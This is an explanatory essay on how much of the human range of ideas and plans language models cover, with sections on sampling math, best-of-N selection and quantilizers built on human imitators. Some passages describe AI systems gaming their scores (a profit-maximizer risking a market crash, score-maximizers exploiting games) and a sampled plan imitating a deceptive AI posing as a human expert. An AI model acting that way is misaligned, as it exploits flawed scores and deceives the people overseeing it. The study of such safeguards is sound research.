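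Doing this for every request would multiply the amount of text the model has to write, and Zhang and colleagues found that quality drops when a model has to produce too many answers at once. The extra text is minor for a slogan but considerable for a long story, unless the model lists only short plans and writes out the one that software picks. A model trained to vary its answers would avoid the extra text. In these studies, neither approach has yet matched the variety of human writers in stories. Prompts left the stories much closer to one another than to human ones, and training methods that reward variety have only shown gains over other models.

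## How much of the human range repeated sampling covers

A developer can take many more samples and keep the useful ones instead of changing the prompt or the training. Whether this works depends on coverage, the share of the human range that has a close counterpart among the model's samples. Yang and colleagues illustrate coverage with uses for a rope. The four human answers are lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, creating a swing, and wearing the rope as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, creating a swing, and using the rope as a lash. Its first answer matches two of the human ones and its second matches one, so coverage is three-quarters. The lash makes the model's answers more diverse but doesn't increase coverage, because no human answer resembles it.

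A varied pool can therefore miss the areas where people's ideas lie. Some of the eccentric prompts that Terwiesch and colleagues gave GPT-4o produced nearly as much variety as the students did, but in a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, the ideas clustered where students had few. Such plots distort distances, and the researchers did not calculate coverage for these pools, so this evidence is only suggestive. With Deng and colleagues' most successful prompts, models filled more combinations of product features than people did, but we can't tell from the totals alone how many of the people's combinations the models found.

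### How many samples a rare idea needs

If a model produces a kind of idea with probability $m$, the chance of getting it at least once in $N$ independent samples is

$$1-(1-m)^N$$

For a 95 percent chance of getting an idea at least once, 59 samples are enough when $m$ is 5 percent, but 598 are needed when it is 0.5 percent. For rare ideas, the number is about $3/m$. If $m$ is 0, no number is enough. The softmax formula gives every token some probability, so $m$ is seldom exactly 0 unless the software drops unlikely tokens, as top-p sampling does. But an idea with a probability of one in a billion would take about three billion samples, which is too many for most purposes.

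Some events in human plots never appeared in 100 model continuations. They may be merely uncommon in the model's output, or the model may be practically unable to produce them. By the same formula, an event with a 3 percent probability would be absent from 100 samples about one time in 20.

An invented example extends this to a whole range of ideas. Suppose people use ten metaphors for time equally often. A model uses one of them 90 percent of the time, four others 2 percent each, four more 0.5 percent each, and the last one never. If $h_k$ is the share of people who use metaphor $k$ and $m_k$ is the model's probability of producing it, expected coverage is

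$$\sum_k h_k\left[1-(1-m_k)^N\right]$$

| Independent samples | Human range covered | Model's probability not yet seen |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 8.4% |
| 100 | 60% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.01% |

The effective number of ideas in a large pool from this model is only about 1.7, yet 1,000 samples cover nine-tenths of the human range. A very repetitive model can thus have high coverage if someone takes enough samples and discards the repeats, although most of the samples are wasted.

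### Estimating what a model has not yet produced

Nobody knows a real model's probabilities for all its ideas, so the last column of the table has to be estimated. The standard method, called the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of ideas that have appeared exactly once by the number of samples. If 100 samples contain 12 such ideas, the chance that the next sample contains a new idea is about 12 percent. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), I. J. Good published the method in 1953, drawing on his wartime code-breaking work with Alan Turing.

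The method works because an idea seen once was, until that sample, an unseen idea. An idea with probability $p_k$ appears exactly once in $N+1$ samples with probability $(N+1)p_k(1-p_k)^N$. Let $f_1$ be the number of ideas that appear once. Adding up the ideas and dividing by $N+1$ gives an identity that *Forking* (2026), a paper on model training, states for possible continuations of a text:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_1]}{N+1}=\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^N$$

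Each term on the right is the chance that an idea is absent from the first $N$ samples and appears in the next one. The sum is therefore the expected probability that the next sample contains a new idea.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a worst-case guarantee that, with 1,000 samples, the estimate of the unseen probability is within about 16 percentage points of the true value at least 95 percent of the time. The estimate is usually much closer. In simulations with 100 possible outcomes, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) found that it closely tracked the true value.

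The estimate doesn't give the number of missing ideas, since an unseen 5 percent could be one idea or a thousand. For that, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, use a method that ecologists apply to species. They study fragments of prompts that change a model's behavior, but the formula would work for ideas too. If $S$ is the number of different items found so far and $f_2$ is the number found exactly twice, the estimated total is

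$$S+\frac{f_1(f_1-1)}{2(f_2+1)}$$

If a sample contains 200 different ideas, 40 of them seen once and 15 seen twice, the estimated total is about 249. This estimate tends to be too low, and Spangher and colleagues stress that it covers only ideas the same sampling process could produce. A new prompt could bring out others.

Both methods describe only the model's range. In the invented example, 100 samples miss only 2.3 percent of the model's probability but 40 percent of the human range. A model that has stopped producing anything new may still miss much of what people would write, so measuring coverage of the human range requires human answers.

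### Four thousand research ideas

The best-known evidence that models run out of ideas comes from Si, Yang and Hashimoto's *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 short research ideas on each of seven topics, such as how to make language models more factual or better at math. Each request included six example ideas and the abstracts of ten papers drawn at random from a relevant set. It also listed the titles of all earlier ideas, with an instruction not to repeat them.

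The researchers counted an idea as a duplicate if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of any earlier idea on the same topic. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas, or 5 percent, were not duplicates. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, and the total number of distinct ideas leveled off. Expert reviewers still rated the system's top ideas as more novel than ideas by 49 human researchers, so a model can produce mostly duplicates and still have its best ideas judged novel.

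The count is less reliable than it looks because each new idea is compared with every earlier one, so the 4,000th has 3,999 chances to match by accident. Suppose a source produces 4,000 different ideas, but any two have an independent 0.5 percent chance of wrongly scoring above 0.8. The test would then find only about 200 non-duplicates, and the running total would level off in the same way. Si and colleagues chose the threshold by inspecting pairs of ideas, but an error rate of one pair in 200 is hard to notice that way.

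Real errors would not be independent, and the model surely repeated itself a good deal. The test can also count a reworded idea as new. But the calculation makes the leveling off weak evidence of a hard limit near 200. The study also has no human comparison, which would require thousands of researchers' ideas on the same topic. For product ideas, Terwiesch and colleagues cite earlier work in which people working independently produced few duplicates even in narrow fields.

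### A thousand product ideas

Terwiesch and colleagues took each of their 200 student ideas and found the nearest idea in a pool of GPT-4o ideas, which they enlarged in steps from 100 to 1,000.

| GPT-4o ideas | Mean distance from a student idea to the nearest GPT-4o idea | Largest such distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.546 | 0.762 |
| 1,000 | 0.478 | 0.711 |

The mean distance fell by about an eighth and was still falling at 1,000 ideas, while the largest distance fell by only about 7 percent. This suggests that some student ideas are much harder for the model to reach, although the largest distance depends on a single student idea at each step.

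The researchers conclude that 1,000 ideas come close to human coverage, but they don't report how near the students' ideas lie to one another. Their spanning-tree results allow a rough estimate, since the links in a tree get shorter as it includes more ideas. The mean link between student ideas was 0.481, and an idea's nearest neighbor can be no farther away than the ideas it is linked to. The average distance from a student idea to the nearest other student idea is therefore at most about 0.48. So 1,000 GPT-4o ideas came about as near to a typical student idea as the other students' ideas did, or not quite as near.

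The mean distance from each human idea to the nearest model idea can fall as the model generates more ideas, even if it produces no new kinds of ideas. If a student proposes a folding shoe rack, the nearest of 50 shoe racks from the model will probably be closer to it than the nearest of five. Some of the decline would occur with almost any large collection of product descriptions. Measuring the same distance to a control pool, such as products for retirees, would show how much.

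### Why one supply ran out and the other did not

The two results can both be true because the studies measured different things. Si and colleagues compared the model's ideas with its own earlier ones and discarded close variants. Terwiesch and colleagues measured how close the model's ideas came to students' ideas, so even a close variant of an earlier idea counted as progress if it was nearer to a student's. A model that had run out of new kinds of products could still get steadily closer to the students' ideas by producing more variants of the kinds it already had.

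The number of samples also matters. The research pools were four times as large, and a curve that levels off by 4,000 samples might still be rising at 1,000. Each research request also included the same six examples and asked for a method within one narrow topic. The product prompt was broader, since almost any cheap object a student might buy would satisfy it.

The choice of model probably explains little. Terwiesch and colleagues found that product ideas from the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were almost exactly as diverse as those from GPT-4o.

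Both models date from 2024. Chen and colleagues tested newer ones on research ideas but asked for only one idea per set of papers, so the study does not show how many different ideas a current model could produce from the same papers. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) comes somewhat closer to measuring this. Groups of AI agents discussed 20 research topics, and the Vendi Score per agent fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven. Multiplying by the number of agents gives totals of about 3.1 and 3.3, so more than doubling the group added almost no variety. However, the agents influenced one another, unlike independent samples.

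### Coverage compared with a second group of people

Yang and colleagues provide the most direct measurement of coverage. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on uses for a rope, lists of unrelated words and short Harry Potter fan fiction. They split the human answers in half, measured how much of one half the other covered, and compared this with the coverage from an equal number of model answers. An answer counted as covered if a sample lay within a fixed distance of it in embedding space, set at the median distance from a human answer to its 15th-nearest human neighbor.

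| Source of samples | Rope uses | Unrelated words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, temperature 0.3 | 20.8% | 22.0% | 39.9% |
| Models, temperature 1.0 | 49.5% | 55.2% | 53.4% |
| Second group of people | 88.9% | 89.4% | 88.5% |

At the higher temperature, the models covered a little over half as much of the human range as people did, and few of their answers fell outside it. For fan fiction, 95.9 percent of the model stories at that temperature lay within the set distance of some human passage, compared with 89.9 percent of the second group's passages.

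The models' shortfall was largest for unusual human answers, which people also covered less well than typical ones. Combining several models produced a larger pool than the second human group's, but it still covered less, and each added model contributed less than the one before. At the pool sizes tested, taking more samples from these models was not enough to match people. Larger models had no consistent advantage over smaller ones from the same family, but none of the five was close to the strongest systems of 2026.

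The percentages depend on how close two texts must be in embedding space to count as a match. With a stricter limit, the models' coverage of rope uses was 21 percent of the human level, and with a looser one it was 60 percent. For stories, a match is also only weak evidence of similar plots. When human and AI judges compared covered fan-fiction passages with the nearest model story, they found the events clearly similar only 32 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for pairs of human passages. Real coverage of plots may therefore be much lower than the percentages in the table.

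The fan-fiction comparison is also weakened by differences between the texts. The model stories were complete and written to a bare prompt, while the human passages came from a fan-fiction site and some were fragments. This may partly explain why the passages that one model missed contained more sentence fragments and more characters from outside the Harry Potter books.

### Keeping the best of many samples

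People who take thousands of samples usually want the best one, not the whole range. The best-of-$N$ method draws $N$ answers from a model, scores each and returns the highest-scoring one. Repeated answers reduce the benefit of drawing more samples. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 4,000 different ideas is expected to be about 3.6 standard deviations above average. If only 200 of the 4,000 are different, and each duplicate is as good as the idea it repeats, the figure is about 2.7.

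Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, show that the success of best-of-$N$ depends on how rarely the model gives the answers one wants. Let $P^*(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ under the desired distribution and $P(y)$ its probability under the model. Their coverage profile is

$$\text{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim P^*}\left[\frac{P^*(y)}{P(y)}\ge N\right]$$

This is the share of desired answers that the model gives at least $N$ times too rarely, so a lower value is better, despite the name. In the invented example, with the human distribution as the desired one, the value is 50 percent at $N=10$ and 10 percent at $N=100$. The researchers prove that a low value is necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ to succeed.

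They also found that ordinary next-word training can produce better coverage than its overall error suggests. In a graph-reasoning task, the Kullback–Leibler divergence grew in proportion to the length of the answer, while the coverage profile did not depend on length. This is encouraging for long texts such as stories, where a bound based on the divergence alone is uninformative. However, coverage sometimes got worse with further training even as the divergence improved. These results also concern only next-word training, not the post-training that turns a model into an assistant.

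So far, this assumes that the software scores answers correctly. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study what happens when it does not. They measure coverage by

$$C=\sum_y\frac{P^*(y)^2}{P(y)}$$

If the best choice is always one particular idea that the model produces with probability $m$, then $C=1/m$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the typical scoring error, defined as the square root of the mean squared error over the model's own answers. For any method that only samples and scores, and any $C$ of at least 16 that the model allows, there are cases in which the chosen answer falls short of the best by at least

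$$\frac14\,\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$$

Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 1 and that $\varepsilon$ is 0.05. The guaranteed loss in the worst case is 0.06 when $m$ is 5 percent and 0.18 when it is 0.5 percent. The loss is larger for rare ideas because errors on them hardly affect the average error. A scorer could be wrong by 0.7 points about an idea that has a 0.5 percent probability and still have an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05. Taking more samples does not change the worst-case bound, but a scorer that judges rare ideas well would do better than the bound.

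More samples can even make the result worse. A larger pool is more likely to include a rare good idea, but also a bad idea that the scorer overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-$N$ can get worse once $N$ is too large. In tests on math word problems, accuracy rose with $N$ and then fell. They designed another selection method that avoids this decline, but it is subject to the same lower bound.

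For research ideas, scoring them may be as much of an obstacle as coverage. Si and colleagues tested whether models could tell the ideas that expert reviewers rated in the top quarter from those in the bottom quarter. The best model was right 53.3 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The experts did little better at predicting one another's judgments, at 56.1 percent. One of the researchers also chose 49 ideas by hand from the system's output. Only 17 of these were among the 49 that the system's automatic ranking placed highest, and the hand-picked set tended to get higher ratings.

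## What the narrowing means for a system that chooses among imitated plans

Best-of-$N$ returns whichever sample scores highest, so a flaw in the scoring can decide the result. A quantilizer's choices may score lower, but there is a limit on how far they depart from a distribution of ordinary plans. The usual proposal is to draw those plans from a model that imitates people. If the model proposes a narrower range of plans than people do, the quantilizer may have fewer good plans to choose from, and it no longer limits departure from human behavior.

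### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor introduced the design in *Quantilizers* (2016) while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, illustrates the problem using the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. The system is scored on profit, which leaves out something people care about, and the harder it searches for the most profitable plan, the more likely it is to find one that takes advantage of that gap.

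A quantilizer needs a score, a fraction $q$ and a base distribution $D$, which gives the probabilities with which the system proposes plans before any selection. It works in three steps:

1. Rank the plans from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Go down the ranking until the plans add up to a share $q$ of the base distribution.
3. Pick one of these plans at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

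The last plan to qualify may take the total past $q$, in which case only part of its probability counts. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, defines the resulting probability of a plan $a$ as

$$Q_q(a)=\begin{cases}D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ ranks above the cutoff}\\[2pt] 1-\sum_{b\text{ above}}D(b)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is at the cutoff}\\[2pt] 0 & \text{if } a \text{ ranks below it}\end{cases}$$

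At $q=1$ the quantilizer copies the base distribution. As $q$ approaches 0, it picks the highest-scoring plan that has any probability in the base.

The guarantee is that no plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base:

$$Q_q(a)\le\frac{D(a)}{q}$$

Plans above the cutoff meet this limit exactly, and plans below it have probability 0. The plan at the cutoff gets the remaining probability. This plan and those above it have a total base probability of at least $q$, so its own base probability is at least $q-\sum_{b\text{ above}}D(b)$. Dividing by $q$ shows that the remaining probability is at most $D(a)/q$.

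The same limit applies to harm. Let $c(a)\ge0$ be the harm that plan $a$ would do and that the score leaves out. Multiplying both sides of the inequality by $c(a)$ and adding up the plans gives

$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a)\le\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

With $q=0.1$, the expected harm is at most 10 times that of picking a plan from the base at random, and with $q=0.01$ at most 100 times. This holds even if nobody knows what the harm is. But the limit is only useful if the base is safe. At $q=0.1$, if one base plan in a million is disastrous, at most one choice in 100,000 will be disastrous, but if one base plan in 20 is, up to half of all choices could be.

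Best-of-$N$ has a similar limit, because it can choose a plan only if that plan appears among the $N$ samples, and the chance of that is at most $N\,D(a)$. Keeping the best of ten samples therefore makes a plan at most ten times as likely as it is under $D$, the same limit as for a quantilizer with $q=0.1$.

Carey shows that the guarantee depends on how the score can be wrong. If the score can miss benefits and harms of any size, a quantilizer has no guarantee, and copying the base is the only strategy that has one. The base might be acceptable on average only because some low-scoring plans have large hidden benefits, and the quantilizer would discard those plans.

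MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Part of the reason is that the limits for each step multiply. A system that picks each of two steps separately at $q=0.1$ can make a particular pair of steps 100 times as likely. If it ranks whole plans instead, the limit stays at 10 times.

### Why the plans would come from an imitator

MIRI suggests weighting each action by how likely a human is to perform it. The quantilizer would be a compromise between a person and a system that maximizes its score. Very few people asked to make money would try to crash the market, so that plan would start with a tiny probability, which the quantilizer could raise by only a limited amount.

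Nobody can write down the probabilities of everything a person might do, and asking hundreds of people before every decision would be slow. The online essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* therefore proposes training a model on human text and prompting it to describe how a good person would accomplish the task. The software would sample plans from this imitator, score them and choose among the best.

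The variety of a model's plans depends partly on whom it imitates. One person in one known situation might make almost the same plan every time, so even a perfect imitator of that person could produce a very narrow range of plans. A more varied base has to represent many people, or one person in many different situations.

### Five plans

An invented example shows what a narrow imitator changes. Plans A to E score from 1 to 5, and each human probability is the share of people who would choose that plan. The last two columns show how a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ chooses from each base distribution.

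| Plan | Score | Human probability | Imitator's probability | Chosen, human base | Chosen, imitator's base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.7 |
| D | 4 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.3 |
| E | 5 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With the human base, plan E fills the top tenth by itself, so the quantilizer always picks it and scores 5. The imitator never produces E. Its top tenth consists of all of D's 0.03 and 0.07 of C's 0.12. Dividing these by 0.1 gives D a probability of 0.3 and C a probability of 0.7, for an expected score of 3.3.

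No value of $q$ recovers E, because $0/q$ is 0. Lowering $q$ raises the expected score but weakens the limit on harm. The imitator's base reaches an expected score of 4 only when $q$ falls to 0.03, which allows a plan to become 33 times as likely as in the base. The human base reaches 4 at $q=0.35$, which keeps every plan below 3 times its base probability.

The limit also has a different meaning, because it now refers to the imitator's probabilities. Let $H(a)$ be the human probability of a plan and $M(a)$ the imitator's. Then

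$$Q_q(a)\le\frac{M(a)}{q}=\frac{M(a)}{H(a)}\cdot\frac{H(a)}{q}$$

For plan B, $M/H$ is $0.80/0.25=3.2$. Measured against human probabilities, the limit for B at $q=0.1$ therefore rises from 10 times to 32 times.

This ceiling holds for any scoring, but the quantilizer in the example never picks B. A plan that a quarter of people choose also can't become more than four times as likely, since no probability exceeds 1. The higher ceiling matters when B is a family of similar plans. Suppose B has 100 variants, and people choose each one 0.25 percent of the time while the imitator chooses each one 0.8 percent of the time. If the score wrongly ranks one harmful variant first, the quantilizer picks it 8 percent of the time, which is 32 times as often as people do. With the human base, it would pick that variant 2.5 percent of the time.

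Leaving out a plan such as E lowers the score the system can reach but doesn't break the limit. Overproducing a plan such as B loosens the limit, and proposing a plan that people never choose removes it for that plan. Carey shows that the worst case is unbounded for any strategy that gives such a plan a positive probability.

The argument that real systems would lose good plans in this way has four premises:

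1. Imitators propose a narrower range of things than people do.
2. Narrowness in ideas carries over to plans.
3. The missing plans include some worth having.
4. Selecting by score cannot bring them back.

### Assistants and models trained to imitate

Most of the evidence for narrowness comes from chat assistants, which developers have tuned to be helpful, not to reproduce what people do. The closest evidence on imitation comes from assistants playing particular people. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) had agents simulate human participants in a shopping study. Duplicates made up 45 percent of the agents' selections, compared with 23 percent of the participants'. The participants were also more satisfied with their choices than the agents were with theirs, so the agents did not reproduce what people wanted especially well.

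Instructions can make a large difference to how closely a model's choices resemble people's. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) used the newsvendor task, in which a seller decides how much stock to order before knowing demand. By default, the models' orders clustered near the theoretical optimum, while people's varied widely. The models behaved most like people when explicitly told to imitate them. Some of the default narrowness therefore comes from the model acting as an assistant and producing the best answer it can, and that part is a poor guide to how the model would behave when imitating people.

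The premise is weaker still for models with less post-training or with training on human answers. In the study of *New Yorker* story endings, the pretrained model varied more in style than people did. Skobelev and colleagues brought small models close to the human level of variety by training them on survey responses. But a model can match human variety overall and still leave out particular plans. The premise is well supported for assistants that act as people, but has little support for models trained only to imitate human plans.

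Carey ran one of the few experiments that combine quantilizers with trained imitators. Small neural networks learned three games from recordings of human play, and the score in each game differed from what the designer wanted. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, when the aim was to move forward and stay up. Systems that maximized the score exploited it in all three games and did worse than the quantilizers. A quantilizer with $q=0.01$ also did much better than plain imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two.

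One of those two was video pinball, the only one of the three games in which the guarantee formally applied. Carey points out that real quantilizers learn from a limited set of human examples and only approximate the intended distribution, so they can fall short of the theory. The experiment did not measure how varied the imitators' play was, so it cannot show whether narrowness was part of the problem.

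### From ideas to plans

A plan has to account for cost, physics and the order of its steps, which an idea for a product can ignore. These constraints could shrink the gap in variety between people and models by ruling out most of the unusual things that people suggest. Feedback could also shrink it by prompting a model to try another plan when its first one fails.

The method in a research proposal is close to a plan. Chen and colleagues report that the total variation distance between the models' ideas and published ones was smaller for methods (0.21 to 0.39) than for motivations (0.35 to 0.52). The distance in the five-plan example is 0.55, so the imitator there is further from people than any of the nine models. But its overproduction of B, by a ratio of 3.2, is realistic, since the models proposed methods that combine earlier work between 4 and 8 times as often as the published authors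 did. These models were assistants, and publication had filtered the human ideas, so an imitator's ratio could be lower.

Computer programs allow a more direct test, because they either solve a problem or fail. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) compared 24 models with people on 1,000 programming problems, using human solutions that had passed the tests. They trained an embedding model to recognize differences in algorithms and used it to measure variety with the Vendi Score. People scored 14.27 on average, with a median of 25 solutions per problem. The most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84 with 50 samples per problem, so the gap remained even when solutions had to work.

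The size of the gap is less certain. On pairs of programs that language-model judges had labeled similar or different, the embedding model rated a similar pair as more alike than a different pair about 73 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The embedding model may still pick up differences in programmers' coding habits that don't change the algorithm, which would inflate the human score. Most of the language models tested were also small or several years old, and neither of the two commercial ones was its developer's strongest.

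*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) tests models on problems whose valid solutions are all known, which avoids having to judge how similar two answers are. Six open models from four developers each returned one default solution far more often than they would have if they had chosen evenly among the valid ones. On the controlled tasks, every pair of models shared defaults. The outputs fit a rule used in software that solves such puzzles, which is to settle the item with the fewest remaining options first. Models that work through a problem in the same order can therefore reach the same answer even when many others are valid. However, the study compared the models with an even spread rather than with people, who may have defaults of their own.

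Models and people can also favor different strategies. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) found the largest difference in geometry, where human solutions tended to add lines to the figure and use relations between its parts, while models more often converted the problem to coordinates. A base made from the models' solutions would be a poor copy of one made from human solutions, even if both were equally varied.

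The gap in variety does not appear on every kind of task. *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) compared programmers who worked with a model to those who worked alone. On algorithmic tasks, the average distance between solutions was 44.9 percent smaller with the model. On open-ended design tasks, solutions written with the model were as varied as those written without it. Because people could edit or reject the model's suggestions, this result does not show that the model's own designs were varied, but it does show that people can produce varied work from narrow suggestions.

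These tasks mostly end with one answer, whereas many plans unfold over time. In *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), agents and people played 20 new text games with hidden rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and hard work doesn't. Players had several attempts and could learn from the results. People tried more varied sequences of actions and repeated themselves less than agents did. Agents sometimes kept using a strategy that partly worked instead of looking for a better one. Feedback therefore did not remove the difference, even with models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. But the agents were trying to win, and a model that imitated human players might explore more.

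People also plan differently from models. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), models simulating users mostly asked for a complete plan at once, while people mostly worked step by step and were stricter about feasibility. Working step by step lets people change course, so their actions may differ from any plan they would have written in advance. A base of written plans and a base of completed actions could therefore have quite different amounts of variety.

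The inference from narrow ideas to narrow plans is well supported for programs and puzzles, but less clearly for open-ended design. None of these studies collected complete real-world plans, such as how to run a business or organize a relief effort, from both people and models trained to imitate them.

### What the missing plans are worth

A missing plan matters only if the quantilizer would have chosen it and the result would have been good. Some of the plans that models leave out may be poor, and models' ideas are sometimes better on average than people's, as GPT-4's product ideas were. But a quantilizer chooses from the top of the distribution, so the average is a poor guide to what it loses.

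In the hidden-rule games that Li and colleagues designed, the best human player had a higher average peak score than the best agent (84.3 against 80.1) but a lower average over all attempts (53.5 against 61.0). Varied play scores lower on most attempts but sometimes finds a better strategy. The comparison favors people somewhat, because the researchers chose the best players by their peak scores. The average peak of the top three players was 79.1, slightly below that of the best agent.

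*Not Yet* (2026) entered strategies by people and by language models in one tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides a fixed number of troops among several battlefields and wins those where they have more troops than the opponent. The human strategies won more, even when the two groups were equally large. The models' strategies looked plausible but were less suited to what opponents actually did. If an imitator replaced the human strategies with ones like the models', the best score available in this game would be lower.

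Variety can also help when circumstances change. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) trained agents to succeed in several ways, and found that this helped them meet users' particular requirements and finish tasks after the environment changed. A ranking made before the change would not show the value of the alternatives, since a backup plan may score no higher than the usual one.

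Other missing plans may be harmful. Suppose plan E scores 5 only because the score leaves out 100 units of harm. People choose E 10 percent of the time, so the expected harm of the human base is 10. A quantilizer with that base and $q=0.1$ always picks E, which raises the harm to 100, the most the guarantee allows. With the imitator's base, which leaves out E, the harm is 0.

Suppose instead that C does the 100 units of harm and E does none. The expected harm is 20 if a person chooses, 0 with the human base and 70 with the imitator's base. The same imitator that prevented all of the harm in the first case now causes most of it. Its effect depends on whether the plans it leaves out are more harmful than those it overproduces, and measures of variety contain no information about that.

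### Changing what the imitator proposes

If a plan's probability is 0, the formula implies that selection can't restore it. If the probability is low but not 0, lowering $q$ can bring the plan within reach of selection, but this also weakens the limit on harm. Drawing more samples has the same effect, since keeping the best of 1,000 can make a plan up to 1,000 times as likely.

A different prompt can change which plans the model proposes. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, a cue that pointed toward a rarely produced solution usually elicited it, so the models could produce most of the rare solutions. Giving such a cue requires already knowing the solution, but randomizing how the problem was presented or the order in which the model searched also increased variety. On the controlled tasks, this worked better than raising the temperature or asking for a random choice, mostly without a meaningful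 loss of valid answers.

Models may also fail to use the variety they have. In a game from *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) that rewards players for giving different answers, two copies of the same model gave the same answer about 26 percent of the time. When one copy's answer came instead from a prompt asking for random answers, the rate fell to about 4 percent. The models had enough different answers to do much better but didn't choose among them randomly enough.

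Combining personas with listing and revising considerably widened the range of product ideas. Deng and colleagues found that even without personas, listing and revising raised the number of combinations of product features from 85 to 152 in pools of 83 sessions. On programming problems, the best strategy that Jangra and Muresan tried reached about 70 percent of the human level of diversity. Pooling all 24 models increased diversity less than prompting a single model well, because the models tended to use the approach most popular among people.

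A wider base may be no closer to the human one, so the guarantee needs checking again after each change. Suppose a new prompt leads the imitator to propose E 5 percent of the time, D 3 percent, and a new plan F 2 percent. F scores 6, and no person would choose it. At $q=0.1$ the quantilizer picks F with probability 0.2, E with 0.5 and D with 0.3. The expected score rises from 3.3 to 4.9, but one choice in five is now F, for which human behavior provides no limit.

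*Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises the same concern about prompts that ask for an extremely capable person. Such a person might invent something with terrible side effects, and very unlikely samples might come from the model imitating a deceptive AI that poses as a human expert. The essay concludes that quantilizing adds little, because whatever makes the system more capable also moves it away from the plans people trust. One reader replied that the tradeoff from filtering matters less than whether the training data were safe.

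Another way to change the base is to have a person make some of the choices. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that keeps several plausible models of the person it imitates. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. Because the models differ, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the person to choose with the remaining probability.

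Suppose that one plausible model has the human probabilities from the five-plan example and another has the imitator's. The lower of the two probabilities for each plan are 0.05, 0.25, 0.12, 0.03 and 0, which add up to 0.45. The system asks the person the other 55 percent of the time, and the person picks E in a tenth of those cases, so E's probability rises from 0 to 0.055. The method also limits overproduction. If the set includes the correct model, the system chooses plan $a$ itself with probability at most $H(a)$, the human probability. Asking the person with probability $\theta$ adds $\theta H(a)$, so the total is never more than twice the human probability.

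Asking 55 percent of the time would defeat the purpose, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator asks less often as it learns. In a simulated travel agency, it asked about 487 times in 32,768 steps. Most steps required no decision, and the requests amounted to about 4 percent of the restaurant recommendations that clients needed. The proof requires that the correct model be among those the imitator considers. The simulation met this requirement because the simulated person followed one of about half a million simple rules, all of which the imitator could consider, but no such complete list exists for plans in ordinary language.

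### A test with held-out human plans

Researchers could measure directly whether an imitator leaves out good human plans. They would collect plans from many people working without AI, then set aside the plans from half of those people. They would give the imitator the same task and information and compare its samples only with the set-aside plans. Comparing the other half's plans with the set-aside plans would show how much an equally large human group covers.

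Average coverage is the wrong target for a quantilizer. In the five-plan example, an imitator with enough samples covers A to D, which account for 90 percent of what people choose, and still misses everything that the human-based quantilizer would pick. The test should therefore score the held-out plans and measure coverage among the best of them. Let $T_q$ be the top-scoring fraction $q$ of the held-out plans and $S$ the imitator's samples. Then

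$$\text{Coverage}_q=\frac{1}{|T_q|}\sum_{h\in T_q}\max_{s\in S}\text{match}(s,h)$$

where the match is 1 if two plans count as the same and 0 otherwise. In the example, the result is 0.9 at $q=1$ and 0 at $q=0.1$.

Jangra and Muresan's coverage score is a useful starting point. It takes two human solutions that use different algorithms and checks whether a model's samples include a match for each. A language model labels each program with its general approach, techniques and data structures, and by their formula one shared label is enough for a match. Two programs that solve a problem differently could therefore match just because both use an array. For plans, a match should require the same main steps, and people who don't know which plans came from the model should check a sample of the judgments.

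The test would also have to measure overproduction by comparing how often the imitator and people propose each kind of plan. The limit depends on the ratio $M/H$, which is hard to estimate for rare plans. If none of 300 people proposes a certain kind, its true share could still be as high as about 1 percent. An imitator that proposes it 5 percent of the time then overproduces it by a factor of at least about 5, and the data set no upper bound on that factor. The most dangerous plans may be ones that only one person in a million would choose, and no affordable study could recruit enough participants to estimate the ratio for those.

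Competitive programming would be a practical place to start, because software can check the solutions and score them by speed. After removing duplicates and problems with few solutions, Jangra and Muresan had 9,193 problems with an average of 176 correct human programs each. Half of that is 88 programs, and the top tenth of those is about nine, which is few for one problem but enough for an average over thousands. Models may have seen many of these solutions in training, so the held-out ones should come from contests held after the training data ends.

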